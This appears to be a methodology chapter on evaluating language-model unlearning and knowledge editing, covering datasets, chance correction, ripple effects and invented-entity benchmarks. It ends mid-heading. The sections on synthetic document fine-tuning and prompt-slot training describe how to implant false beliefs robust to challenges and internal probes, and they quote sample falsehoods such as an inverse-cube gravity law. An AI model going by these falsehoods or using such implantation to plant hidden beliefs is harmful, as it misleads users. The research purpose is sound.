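In *LUNAR*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) asked a reference model for the date of a contract between two invented companies. The true date was in 1998, but the model made up one in 2002. They count this as a fault and prefer a model that says it cannot determine the date. An experimenter has to decide in advance whether success means making up a date, as the reference model does, or saying that the date cannot be determined.

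Neighbour facts have to be true statements that the model has learned. Sondej and Yang found that unlearning the capital of France disrupted similar true statements but not false ones. A neighbour set full of statements the model never learned could show no damage even if the method disrupts related facts that the model does know.

Format affects results. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes the return of unlearned material more to similar sentence structure than to a shared topic. According to *From Domains to Instances* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), when questions follow a fixed template, a method can learn to suppress the template while the fact remains available to anyone who rephrases the question. TOFU tests models on the same questions it trained them on, so *OpenUnlearning* (2025) uses paraphrased questions instead.

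No stand-in fully preserves every property. Ordinary facts have realistic neighbours and frequencies, but no known source or reference model. At the other extreme, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026), in *Behemoth*, trained a small model entirely on artificial facts about 120,000 numbered subjects. They knew all of the model's training data, but accepted that it only loosely resembled real text.

Independence also conflicts with realism, because real facts are connected. The best compromise is to record every connection. Iofinova and Alistarh made three versions: one with independent facts, one in which one fact completely determined another, and one in which the object of each fact was the subject of another. The relearning test needs independent facts, but testing whether an edit also changes the facts that follow from it requires connected ones.

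### The arithmetic of guessing

If a question has N equally likely answers, a model that knows nothing is right with probability 1/N.

| Question | Equally likely answers | Guess rate | Expected correct guesses in 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-option multiple choice | 4 | 25% | 5 |
| Birth year within a 50-year range | 50 | 2% | 0.4 |
| Artificial fact in *Behemoth* | 400 | 0.25% | 0.05 |
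| Six-digit code | 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.00002 |

A low guess rate makes small experiments much more informative. A model that guesses on 20 four-option questions will get eight or more right about one time in ten, so a score of 40% is weak evidence that it knows anything. If it guesses 20 birth years, it will get three or more right less than 1% of the time. A single correct six-digit code is close to proof that the model knows the code, unless it gets many tries. With 1,000 different guesses, the chance of a hit rises to one in a thousand.

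To compare formats, Atil and colleagues correct scores for chance:

corrected score = (score − guess rate) / (1 − guess rate)

Corrected for guessing, a raw score of 40% becomes 20% on four-option questions but about 39% on birth years. The formula assumes that a model either recalls the answer or picks at random. A model that can rule out two of the four options will score 50% without recalling any answer. A score well below the guess rate is also suspicious, because consistently avoiding the right option requires recognising it. The correction sets negative results to zero, which hides this sign of remaining knowledge, so experimenters should report the raw score as well.

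The answers also have to be equally likely in practice. If 30 of 100 invented people were born in 1970, a model that always answers "1970" scores 30%, not 2%. Drawing each year at random prevents this.

### Three worked translations

#### One person's deletion request

Suppose a man asks a company to remove his address, employer and family details from its model. As a stand-in for this case, an experimenter trains a model on biographies of 200 invented people, then tries to remove one person's details. The experimenter judges the result against a reference model trained only on the other 199 biographies.

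This preserves the central demand of the request, to remove every fact about one name while keeping similar facts about other people. It also gives the experimenter known answers that a model is unlikely to guess.

A stand-in whose biographical documents are all known loses the difficulty of finding a person's data. Xu and colleagues note that a real unlearning request may not correspond to any known set of training records, and that a convenient forget set can leave out some of the relevant records. The experimenter can restore this difficulty by withholding a few of the biographical documents from whoever runs the unlearning method.

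*Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* found that unlearning is harder when one text mixes details to forget with details to keep. The stand-in also loses this mixing. TOFU doesn't have it because whole authors are removed, and each author's material is separate. An invented wedding report would have it if the model had to forget the groom's address but remember the bride's occupation.

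Tests on invented people don't reproduce the harm a wrong answer can cause. If the unlearned model makes up an employer for a real man, the mistake could damage his reputation, but the same mistake about an invented man harms nobody. The experimenter should therefore count made-up answers separately from "I don't know" answers.

#### A hazardous subfield beside a useful one

A developer may want to remove a model's knowledge of dangerous pathogens but keep the biology that doctors need. A harmless version could remove what a model knows about volcanoes but keep what it knows about earthquakes. As in the pathogen case, the target is broad, the model learned it in pretraining, and it shares a large vocabulary with the knowledge to be kept, since volcanoes and earthquakes both involve faults, plates and molten rock.

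A harmless stand-in must also preserve the uncertain boundary between what the model should forget and what it should retain. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) lists the forget and retain sets of TOFU as fully separable, those of RWKU as partly separable and those of WMDP as not separable. If the harmless topic is volcanic eruptions, for example, the experimenter has to decide beforehand whether facts about the small earthquakes that precede an eruption belong in the forget set.

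The test needs two sets of questions close to that boundary. The first set covers neighbouring knowledge that the model should keep, in this case about earthquakes. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) adds safe questions of this kind to WMDP because a general exam can miss damage to adjacent subjects. The second set contains new questions about volcanoes, which the model should no longer be able to answer. New questions are necessary because the unlearning methods tested in *RippleBench* (2025) mostly suppressed particular examples rather than the underlying subject. After unlearning, models did badly on WMDP's own biology questions but much better on closely related ones.

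Like any pretrained target, the stand-in has no reference model. It is also a more common topic than expert virology, since volcanoes appear in school geography books. A more obscure topic, such as the dating of ancient lava flows, would be a closer match. The real target also includes practical skill, which the experimenter can partly represent by asking the model to work out the age of a lava flow from invented measurements. The stand-in cannot reproduce the special way safety-trained models process harmful text.

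#### An outdated fact

Iofinova and Alistarh use (Germany, Chancellor, Friedrich Merz) as an example of a fact triple. A model trained before Merz took office will name his predecessor, and an edit should correct it. Because this fact concerns living politicians, an experimenter could instead update the number of known moons of Saturn, which rises as astronomers discover more. Correcting that number harms nobody, and as in the Merz example, the model learned the old answer in pretraining, many documents repeat that answer, and the new one is true.

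Replacing an edit about Germany's chancellor with one about a planet's number of moons loses most of the consequences. A new chancellor also changes who leads the cabinet and who represents Germany at a summit, whereas few other facts depend on the number of moons. These connections are part of what makes editing hard, since *GONE* (2026) notes that editing methods often have difficulty leaving other facts unchanged when facts are densely connected.

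An invented chess club can supply the missing consequences. The experimenter inserts the name of its president and a rule that the president signs all membership cards, then edits in a new president. The model should name the new president as the signer of the cards and still name the old one as the previous president. An edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome does not test this last ability. The model has not had long exposure to the club's old president, as it has to the old answer about the moons, so the two stand-ins work best together.

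Xu and colleagues add that an edit counts as removal only if someone has tested whether the old fact still influences the model. In the club example, the experimenter could ask the model to write a letter welcoming a new member and check whose name is at the bottom.

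## Choosing facts to edit

An editing experiment needs a question with two answers, the one the model gives now and the one it should give after the edit. If the model doesn't give the first answer before the edit, there is nothing to change. If the second answer is already likely, the experiment will overstate the effect of the editing method.

### zsRE and CounterFact

The standard data sets for testing editors, inherited from earlier work, are zsRE and CounterFact. For zsRE, Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017) collected crowd-written questions for each relation so that software could extract facts from text by answering them, as described in *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*. A question about a place might be "In which country is x?", with the name filled in. Editing researchers later reused the questions, which weren't designed for editing. In the version that Meng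 and colleagues used, each of the 10,000 records contains a fact to insert, a rephrasing and an unrelated fact.

A problem with zsRE is that a model may already have learned the fact an edit is supposed to insert. Unedited GPT-2 XL scored 22.2% on the facts to be inserted. Pohl and colleagues found 27.8% for an unedited GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, under the usual zsRE scoring, which gives partial credit for each correct token. The figure was 6.6% when they looked for the full answer in text the model generated, so some of the apparent knowledge comes from the scoring.

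CounterFact avoids most of this by using false answers, which the model is unlikely to have learned. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) describes it as adapted from ParaRel, a collection of reworded factual prompts, and from the public database Wikidata. The false answers were meant to start with low scores compared to the true ones, because earlier tests had often used answers that the model already rated as likely. An edit succeeds if the false answer becomes more probable than the true one.

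Even so, the unedited GPT-2 XL preferred the false answer on 22.2% of CounterFact records (by coincidence the same figure as on zsRE), and GPT-J did so on 16.3%. The model probably did not know the original fact in those cases, so an edit had little to overwrite. *STEAM* (Jeong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) therefore analysed only records for which the model still held the true fact.

Both data sets draw on sources full of real people. One CounterFact edit changes the field of the physicist Pierre Curie to medicine. Curie died in 1906, so the edit is unlikely to harm him. But when Meng and colleagues made this edit with two older methods, the model also began to describe another physicist, Robert Millikan, as a medical scientist. An edit about a dead person can therefore produce false claims about a living colleague who was not a target. Experimenters who use either data set should remove the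 living people from it and be cautious about editing facts about dead people who have living peers.

### Implausible replacements

Researchers usually draw the false answer at random from the answers to the same kind of question, so the capital of France might become London. The false answer is then of the right type, but it may not be believable. In *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) give an example from MQuAKE, a data set of multi-step questions, in which an edit moves the United Kingdom from Europe to Oceania. They then ask who is likely to win the 2028 European football championship, but the edit leaves it unclear whether a British team should count.

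Zheng and colleagues estimated how common this problem is by counting the Wikipedia articles that mention both a fact's subject and its original answer. In the counterfactual part of MQuAKE, 38% of subject-answer pairs appear together in at least 1,000 articles, compared with 10% in CounterFact. After they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on edits to such well-connected facts, it answered only 17.86% of questions about related facts correctly. A low score like this could reflect a weak method or a badly chosen fact, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone.

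Random edits can also become harmful when someone writes training text for them. In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a news story to explain each edit. One random edit credits a popular fantasy series to the poet T. S. Eliot. The edit seems harmless by itself, but in the story explaining it, the series' living author confesses to plagiarism.

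Gao and colleagues built FictBio to make edits more realistic. They started from the second part of MQuAKE, which contains real changes such as new heads of government and company chiefs. They then replaced the new office-holders with invented people. In FictBio, the British prime minister is Eleanor Sterling, a Methodist from York who once worked for BP. Her universities and employers are real, so an experimenter can ask questions that combine facts about her with facts the model has already learned. The instructions for writing her story forbid naming the real predecessor. This rule was meant to avoid confusion, but it also keeps a living politician out of the text.

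Gao and colleagues kept a case only if both models they studied could answer every unedited step and could also answer the whole question using the old fact. A wrong answer after the edit is therefore unlikely to come from a gap that existed before it. This filter left 382 cases based on 38 new facts.

Ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, produced perfect direct recall on both FictBio and MQuAKE's counterfactual part. On questions that required reasoning from the new facts, it scored 86.5% on FictBio and 23.7% on MQuAKE. The number of edited facts each question depends on may explain part of this gap, along with the implausibility of MQuAKE's edits. Some MQuAKE questions depend on as many as four edited facts, and on the 32 FictBio questions that depend on two or three, the score was only 36.5%.

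Better evidence comes from asking the same model the same questions with and without step-by-step reasoning. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen3 with their own method, using final answers only. When the model reasoned before answering, its score on FictBio barely changed, from 93.8% to 94.4%, but its score on MQuAKE fell from 89.0% to 43.6%. In one case it recalled the false marriage it had learned, labelled it "fictional" in its reasoning, and went back to the old answer. The score of Llama 3.1 70B, which writes shorter reasoning, fell much less, from 84.8% to 78.3%. Implausibility therefore seems to matter most for models that reason at length, as the strongest current models do.

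Zheng and colleagues went further than replacing people and invented whole future events, such as a typhoon that strikes Japan and floods Okinawa in 2032. Human checkers made sure that the wind speed matched the typhoon's severity and that no two disasters occupied the same place and time. Because such events contradict almost nothing the model has learned, they are good for testing how it learns new information, but they cannot be used to test whether an editing method can overwrite what it already learned.

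### Four classes of plausibility

Slocum, Minder and colleagues tested plausibility directly in *Believe It or Not* (October 2025). They implanted 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model with 70 billion parameters. They sorted the facts into four classes.

| Class | Facts | What the false fact contradicts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Basic knowledge of the world | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
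| Subtle | 5 | Technical knowledge, on closer inspection | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| Before the cutoff | 5 | Reports of a recent event | The Jedek language lost its last speaker in 2022 |
| After the cutoff | 5 | Nothing in the training text | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 |

One of the egregious facts is that professional bakers bake cakes at 450 degrees Fahrenheit, when the usual temperature is 350. For each fact, Slocum and colleagues wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it is true. These paragraphs can settle questions that a single sentence leaves open, such as whether a year still has the same length if gravity follows an inverse cube law.

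They compared three ways of implanting the facts:

- Prompting: a language model wrote 20 persuasive instructions for each fact, and the experimenters used the most effective one. The model's weights did not change.
- AlphaEdit: this editor calculates a direct change to the weights of one layer while trying to protect other facts. The experimenters broke each description into single-sentence edits, such as changing the best baking temperature from 350 to 450.
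- Synthetic document fine-tuning: a language model wrote 40,000 documents that treat the false fact as true, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The experimenters then trained the model on them, together with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

Without the web pages and a short marker at the start of each synthetic document, the model tended to bring up the implanted fact in answers to unrelated questions. The 40,000 documents contained about 20 million tokens and cost around $80 per fact to generate with the model the experimenters mostly used. The false fact usually began to take hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Training on paraphrases of one description worked about as well as training on varied documents when the experimenters asked about the fact directly, but much less well when the fact was only indirectly relevant.

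#### The tests

Slocum and colleagues use "belief" to mean how closely an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in pretraining, and they measured this in three ways.

Generality is whether the model uses the edited fact when the prompt doesn't mention it. For the cake's baking temperature, the model was asked to write code for a smart oven, describe heat safety in a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's budget for equipment maintenance. The budget depends on baking temperature only indirectly, because hotter ovens wear out sooner and so need more maintenance.

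To test robustness, the experimenters told the model that someone had just trained it on something false and that it should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the error in a text that agreed with the false fact, and had a second model argue against that fact over four turns of conversation. In most of the generality and robustness tests, another language model judged whether each answer fitted the true or the false version of the fact, and the experimenters excluded ambiguous answers.

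The third measure uses a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal states. The experimenters trained one on 200 true and false statements about ordinary subjects, then checked whether it classed the implanted fact as true and the original as false. For a stricter test, they implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model. They then trained new probes to separate false statements from true ones and tested them on a subject left out of their training.

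#### Results by class

Facts about events after the training cutoff were the easiest to implant. After synthetic document fine-tuning, even the stricter probes could not distinguish any of them from true statements. But the unedited model also scored high on these facts. The experimenters had picked surprising real events, so the false version, in which the event never happened, often sounded more likely than the truth. zsRE has the same weakness. A high score on this class of facts is therefore weak evidence that the edit worked, unless the unedited model's score is reported too.

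Facts from before the cutoff are better evidence, because the model's training data included reports that contradicted them. Synthetic documents produced beliefs that survived challenges and affected related tasks, and the stricter probes failed to detect three of the five. Subtle technical falsehoods did about as well in the behavioural tests, but the stricter probes still detected them.

Egregious facts gave mixed results. A model trained to accept the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, and the error also affected its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when the experimenters showed it a text stating the law and asked what was wrong, it identified the law as false. The edit to the cake fact was more robust. Another model, Qwen3-32B, compared both temperatures in its reasoning and described 350 degrees as common advice, but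 still chose 450.

Prompting did well on generality but very poorly when the implanted facts were challenged. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often implanting one consequence of a fact without the rest. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which received a list of short sentences while fine-tuning received 20 million tokens. AlphaEdit is also designed more for single facts than for long descriptions. The probe results may also be misleading, because the synthetic documents used more words of surprise than ordinary text, and a probe might have detected those words instead of disbelief.

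Some classes have as few as five facts, so the exact order of the classes is uncertain. The general pattern is more convincing, because the unedited model's probabilities predicted it. Slocum and colleagues gave the model the true and false answers to a question and recorded the probability it assigned to the false one. Across the 24 facts, this probability accounted for about 60% of the variation in success on most tests.

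Some of the facts are poor choices for an experiment that is meant to harm no one. One is the false claim that a living professional golfer turned down $200 million from a rival league out of loyalty to his tour. The claim is flattering, but it attributes an invented decision to a real man. Another reverses the result of a vote on abortion rights in Kansas, and a third is a made-up report of strong trial results for a drug against ALS, a fatal nerve disease. A patient could make a decision based on those results. The experiment needed recent events from the model's training data, but the reopening date of a museum would have worked as well.

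### Facts supplied in the prompt

Synthetic document fine-tuning takes a new training run for every fact or set of facts. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (November 2026), Sutradhar and Roger tried to replace those runs with a single run. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, and placed the relevant fact in a labelled slot before each document. After training, they put a new false fact in the slot and questioned the model as usual.

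An answer counted as belief only if the model acted on the fact and never mentioned the slot or the prompt, even in its reasoning. On simple questions about new facts, the belief rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts, and 0.86 after training on 10,000. These new facts came from the same generator as the training facts. Rates were lower on false facts from two public data sets. When a user pushed back, belief was also weaker than after ordinary synthetic document fine-tuning.

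The classes ranked in a different order this time. On questions about consequences and on rough estimates, the model used egregious, subtle and before-cutoff facts nearly as often as models trained on each fact separately. Facts from after the cutoff did worse on every test. The model had no prior information about those events, so its answers tended to cite the prompt as the source. A fact that is easy to implant with one method can therefore be hard to implant with another, which is a good reason to include all four classes in any comparison of methods.

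The false fact in this approach lasts only as long as the prompt, so the approach does not edit a particular fact in the weights. It could still help an experimenter screen hundreds of candidate facts before implanting a few. The model trained with the slot also kept most of its ability to tell real things from invented ones, which matters for invented targets. Models trained on a single false fact lost more of that ability.

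### Ripple effects

If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, other answers have to change with it. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call these changes ripple effects. They write an edit as

δ: (e, r, o) → (e, r, o*)

where e is the subject, r the relation, o the old object and o* the new one. The ripple effect R(δ) is the set of other triples that the model has to add, change or delete to be consistent with the edit. The size of that set is the edit's severity. Moving the whole city of Rome to France would be far more severe than moving one tower, since it would change the country of the Colosseum and every other building in the city.

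An experimenter should write out the consequences before making the edit. For the tower, a short list looks like this:

| Question | Before | After | Should it change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In which country is the Eiffel Tower? | France | Italy | Yes, it follows from the new city |
| Which river runs through the tower's city? | Seine | Tiber | Yes, it combines the edit with a fact about Rome |
| In which city is Le Jules Verne, a restaurant in the tower? | Paris | Rome | Yes, it combines the edit with a fact about the restaurant |
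| In which city is La Tour Eiffel? | Paris | Rome | Yes, it is another name for the tower |
| Whose company built the tower? | Gustave Eiffel's | Gustave Eiffel's | No |
| In which city is the Louvre? | Paris | Paris | No |
| What is the capital of France? | Paris | Paris | No |
| Which city held the world's fair for which the tower was built? | Paris | Unclear | Leave it out |

The last question has no right answer until someone decides whether the tower moved to Rome or always stood there. A written description like those in *Believe It or Not* would specify which. Otherwise the question should be left out, because any score on it would be arbitrary.

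The river question combines two facts. If (Eiffel Tower, located in, Rome) and (Rome, river, Tiber) are both true, the river of the tower's city is the Tiber. A model can get this wrong because the edit failed, because it never could name Rome's river, or because it can state both facts but does not combine them. Only the last is a failure to propagate the edit. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) distinguishes these cases by scoring the edited step, the unedited step and the combined question. It also separates questions in which the edited fact comes first from those in which it comes second.

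#### MQuAKE and RippleEdits

MQuAKE supplies such questions. Its counterfactual part has 1,000 cases for each length of two, three and four steps, and its part based on real changes has 1,868 cases, according to *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025). Each case asks its question in three wordings. In experiments on the real changes, *MQuAKE* (2023) reports that every method except fine-tuning had near-perfect success on the edits themselves but did much worse on questions with several steps. Letting the model reason step by step helped a lot. Zheng and colleagues point out that the real changes are now dated. A newer model's training data already includes the fact that Rishi Sunak became British prime minister, so inserting it tests very little.

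RippleEdits, the benchmark by Cohen and colleagues, covers more kinds of consequence. It has 2,000 edits based on recently recorded facts, 1,000 based on random facts and 1,000 about popular subjects, with roughly 19 to 27 test questions per edit. Besides the kinds of question in the table, it tests relations that have several right answers. If an edit gives the musician Prince an extra brother, the model should still name his sister when asked about his siblings. A problem with the benchmark is that it attaches random relatives to real people, including a new wife for a living billionaire in one illustration.

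Cohen and colleagues tested an edit only when it had worked, and a consequence only when the model had known the relevant facts beforehand. Even so, methods that change the weights averaged only 38% to 66% accuracy across the kinds of question. Models did well when a question used another name for the subject. Logical consequences were much harder for popular subjects. With the editor ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on these consequences was 53.8% for random facts and 5.5% for popular ones. Popular subjects have more connected facts, so edits to them are more severe.

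Whether logical consequences are the hardest kind depends on the editor. *ChainEdit* (2025) describes them as the most challenging, but on GPT-2, one of the three editors Cohen and colleagues tested was better at them than at combining facts, and two were worse.

At least 68% of the failures examined were refusals or new errors, not the old answer, so checking only that the old answer is gone would miss most of the damage. Experiments also need the unedited model's score for comparison. When Pohl and colleagues ran RippleEdits on GPT-J and searched the model's text for the right answers, the unedited model scored 54.3%, slightly higher than the model edited with any of the four methods. Some correct answers are ones the model already gave before the edit, so answers that should change need to be scored separately from answers that should stay the same.

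Jeong and colleagues offer an explanation for the weak ripple effects. They compared a model's internal states for edited facts, such as the Eiffel Tower being in London, with its states for real facts about London, such as the location of Big Ben. The two sets of states diverged from the middle layers on. For real facts, the probability of "London" rose gradually through the layers, but for edited facts it jumped in the middle layers, as if the edit had linked the prompt directly to the word. When they steered the edit towards the states for real facts, GPT-J's score on questions that require reasoning from the edit rose from 32.4% to 37.0%. The improvement is small, so the divergence is probably only part of the explanation.

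Nobody can list every consequence of editing a real-world fact. Some researchers therefore study editing damage in small artificial networks of facts, where they can list every consequence. Experimenters who edit real-world facts can at best choose edits whose main consequences are few enough to list on a page.

### A selection procedure

1. Confirm that the model knows the original. Ask for it in at least three wordings and keep the fact only if the model answers correctly each time. Then check the facts needed for the follow-up questions, including those about the new answer. A model that does not know which river runs through Rome cannot show whether it has connected the tower to the Tiber. This step also favours well-known subjects: GPT-2 could answer 71% of the follow-up questions about popular subjects in RippleEdits but only 33% of those about random ones.

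2. Prefer places, objects and invented entities. Bridges, moons, minerals and museums all have plenty of checkable facts. When filtering an existing data set, look at the answers as well as the subjects, because a question about a company may have a living person as its answer. If the experiment needs a person, invent one and attach real places and institutions, as in FictBio, without giving those institutions anything to be ashamed of.

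3. Imagine that someone believes the false answer and acts on it. A cook who believes the cake fact will burn a cake. A false dose, emergency number, voting date or flood warning could do much more harm. Some facts about places fail this test too, such as which country owns a disputed town.

4. Choose a replacement that is easy to recognise. It should be of the same type as the original, and the unedited model should give it a low probability. It should also be unlikely to turn up by accident. Pohl and colleagues asked where the Italian politician Alcide De Gasperi had worked, and an automatic check accepted the model's answer because the text later gave Rome as his birthplace. For the Eiffel Tower, a smaller city such as Turin would cause fewer false matches than Rome.

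5. Sample across plausibility and popularity. The unedited model's probability for the false answer is a better guide to plausibility than the rating it gives when asked, according to Slocum and colleagues. For popularity, page views or the number of Wikidata entries will do. Facts after the cutoff need their own group, because the model has no old answer to replace. The winner of an invented chess tournament is a harmless example.

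Suppose an experimenter divides the remaining facts into three levels of plausibility and three of popularity, with ten facts in each of the nine groups. A success rate near 50% in one group would have a margin of error of about 30 percentage points, so only very large differences between single groups could be distinguished from chance. Pooling the three popularity groups gives 30 facts at each level of plausibility and a margin of about 18 points. That is enough to detect a collapse like the one Qwen3 showed on MQuAKE when it reasoned step by step, but not to rank two editors whose success rates differ by five points.

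## Building invented people, companies and relations

A model has no information about an invented person until an experimenter trains it on facts about that person. The experimenter can therefore control every fact in an invented world, as long as the facts are varied, belong to nobody real and connect in known ways. Most unlearning data sets of invented facts copy the design of TOFU or are meant to fix a flaw in it.

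### TOFU

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, wanted to imitate a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article. They expected deletion requests to concern people like this, and they doubted that it makes sense for a model to forget a former president or a pop star. They had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors, then fine-tuned models on these. The forget set contains 2, 10 or 20 authors, and the retain set contains the rest.

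Two further sets of questions, on real authors and on general facts about the world, show how far any damage spreads. If a method harms only answers about the other invented authors, it has probably disturbed the recent fine-tuning. If answers about real authors also get worse, the method has damaged pretrained knowledge too. The forgetting score compares the model with a reference model that was never trained on the forgotten authors.

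Researchers still use TOFU, but its full-sentence answers let a model score well above zero on word matching without knowing the facts. In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a reference model without ten of TOFU's invented authors, then gave it the correct answers about them one token at a time. It predicted 61% of the next tokens correctly. Much of an answer such as "She was born in Lisbon" follows from the question, and only the place name shows whether the model knows the fact.

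### Generator clichés

The invented authors in TOFU are varied only because Maini and colleagues discarded their first attempt, in which they asked GPT-4 for 50 authors without specifying any details. Most of those authors were born between 1970 and 1980, with a very high concentration in 1975, and August birthdays were especially common. The words "echoes", "shadows", "tides" and "whispers" recurred in their book titles. Most had a university education and a "magical" writing style, and none wrote self-help books.

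Clichés like these raise the guess rate, since a model can score well by always giving the most common answer. The model under test may also have learned the same clichés from similar pretraining text, and would then tend to guess them without any fine-tuning. Maini and colleagues therefore fixed each invented author's birthplace, birth year, gender, genre and parents' occupations in advance. For the book titles, they supplied random keywords from a list of real books.

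*FAME* (Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues, 2025) generated invented actors in five languages, with and without details fixed in advance, and compared 50 actors per language from each method. When the language model chose freely, only 42% to 82% of the names were distinct, depending on the language, whereas names from a name-generating program were all distinct. Fixing the hobbies in advance raised the share of distinct ones from 32–58% to at least 85%. Birthplaces became no more varied in English or Spanish, because the lists covered only the United Kingdom and Spain, while the unconstrained model had also used cities in countries such as Canada and Mexico.

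The safest method is to have a program draw every answer that will be tested and to use the language model only for the surrounding prose.

### What other structures can test

#### Templated biographies

TOFU adds its invented writers to a model that has already been trained on much of the internet. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this by training small models from scratch on only invented biographies. Their data set, bioS, has 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and city of work. A program draws the details and puts each one into a sentence chosen from about 50 templates. Because the biographies are the model's entire training text, the experimenter can study where the model stores a fact and how the wording of the text affects this.

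Allen-Zhu and Li's models, when trained on one biography per person, reproduced the text almost perfectly but could hardly answer questions about it. After fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, they scored 9.7% on questions about the other half. With five biographies per person, reworded and with the sentences shuffled, they scored 96.6%.

A classifier that read the models' internal states helped explain the difference. When a model had trained on a single biography per person, the classifier identified the person's employer only 2% of the time until just before the employer's name appeared. The model had tied the employer to the preceding sentences instead of to the person. With five shuffled biographies per person, the classifier was nearly always right by the end of the person's name. An unlearning method tested on the single biographies would mostly be removing a memorised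 passage.

Templates make this variety easy to produce. *Physics of Language Models* (2024), a follow-up, counts 50⁶ × 6! possible biographies per person, or about 11 trillion, using 50 templates for each of six details and any order of sentences.

Most details in bioS are independent, but a person's city of work depends on their employer. The city is also easier to guess than the employer, because many of the companies are in New York. *How do language models learn facts? (2025)* uses an adapted version in which no fact follows from another. This version suits a study of recall, but it can't be used to test whether a model can infer a removed fact from those that remain.

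#### Actors with separable facts

A person may want a company to delete their address but keep their list of films. TOFU cannot represent this request because its forget sets include every fact about the chosen authors. FAME has 1,000 invented actors and directors, with 20 separate facts about each, including an address, a notable award and a hobby. One version of its forget set covers whole people, and another covers only some of the facts about a person, which allows it to represent the request.

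Savelli and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model to reply that it did not know the forgotten answers, then measured how closely its replies matched the original answers on a scale from 0 to 100. In the version where the model had to forget whole actors, the score fell from 79.5 to 0.1. In the version where it had to forget only some facts, the score fell only to 65.4. A model can apparently learn to refuse every question about a name, but that doesn't work if it still has to answer half of them. The difference was much smaller in a 3-billion-parameter model, which had learned the original answers less well.

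A score of 0.1 is not ideal either, since the reference model scored 29.2 by giving wrong answers in the right form. Anyone who compared the models could tell that the one that refused to answer had been trained on these people.

FAME also shows whether a method works equally well in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. But each actor appears in only one language, so an experimenter would have to translate the questions to find out whether a fact removed in English is still available in French.

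#### Companies and contracts

The invented authors in TOFU have almost no connections with each other. Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *How Data Inter-connectivity Shapes LLMs Unlearning*, first tried to add some by making up friendships, collaborations and other relationships between authors and replacing half of the questions about the authors to be forgotten. This made little difference to the results, so they built a new kind of data set, PISTOL, from contracts.

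Each contract connects two companies, or a company and an employee, and has 20 details such as a signing date. A program fills in the details without using a language model, so they contain none of the clichés that language models produce. The answers are short, so a score does not depend on repeated wording. The experimenter decides who has a contract with whom, and can therefore test whether connections make a fact harder to remove.

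In one data set, company A has eight contracts, company B has seven and company C has one. Qiu and colleagues used five methods to remove either the A–B contract or the A–C contract from three models. Their score combines how much of the contract remains with how much other knowledge the method damages. Removing the A–B contract gave the worse score in 14 of the 15 comparisons. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use (2025)* later found the same pattern.

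A second data set had three groups of ten companies, with 9, 21 and 45 contracts. Gradient ascent did worse as the number of contracts grew, while a method that trains the model to prefer replies such as "I don't know" was barely affected. Tests on isolated facts may therefore overstate how well some methods work more than others. But the experiments do not fully separate the effect of connections between facts from the effect of frequency, because when a company has more contracts, its name also appears in more of the training text.

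PISTOL also shows why the neighbour facts should include some of the same type as the target. After Llama 2 unlearned a sales contract by gradient ascent, it scored 0.77 out of 1 on a sales contract between two unrelated companies and 0.96 on an unrelated employment contract. Unlearning an employment contract lowered its scores more on other employment contracts than on sales contracts.

#### Events and documents

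Models learn real facts from news stories, blogs and encyclopedias, not from lists of questions. *FICTIONALQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan et al., 2025) imitates this with 100 invented events. GPT-4o wrote an outline of each event, documents in five styles based on that outline, and questions about each document. Kirchenbauer and colleagues then excluded from their tests the questions GPT-4o could answer without seeing the documents.

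This structure lets an experimenter test separately whether a model retains the wording of a document and whether it retains the fact in it. An experimenter could remove a news article about an event, then check whether the model can still recite the article and whether it can still answer questions about the event. The other data sets have too little ordinary prose for this test.

FictionalQA also gives reason for caution about all inserted facts. Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on documents about two-thirds of the events and tested it with four-option questions.

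| Questions about | Before training | After training | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in the training documents | 31.9% | 45.3% | 13.4 |
| Events the model never saw | 30.5% | 43.4% | 12.9 |

Nearly all of the improvement also appeared on events that the model knew nothing about. The model had mostly learned what answers in this data set look like, or had benefited from similarities between events. Some answer options also had obvious faults. "Western and Eastern" was an option in almost a third of the questions, even when the question asked for a person. A question about an ice-cream entrepreneur offered the similar names Lila Sorvino, Dr. Lila Harrington and Lillian Abbott, even though the prompts for the events had included random words to increase variety.

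If an experimenter had reported only the first row of the table, the 13-point gain would have looked like successful insertion. Every invented data set should therefore include some people or events that are left out of the training text, along with the same kinds of questions about them. The score on those questions measures how well a model can do from the format alone.

Models also memorised the outlines quickly, but those trained only on outlines improved least on the questions. A list of facts is a poor substitute for varied prose in training, which agrees with the results from bioS.

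### Names that belong to someone

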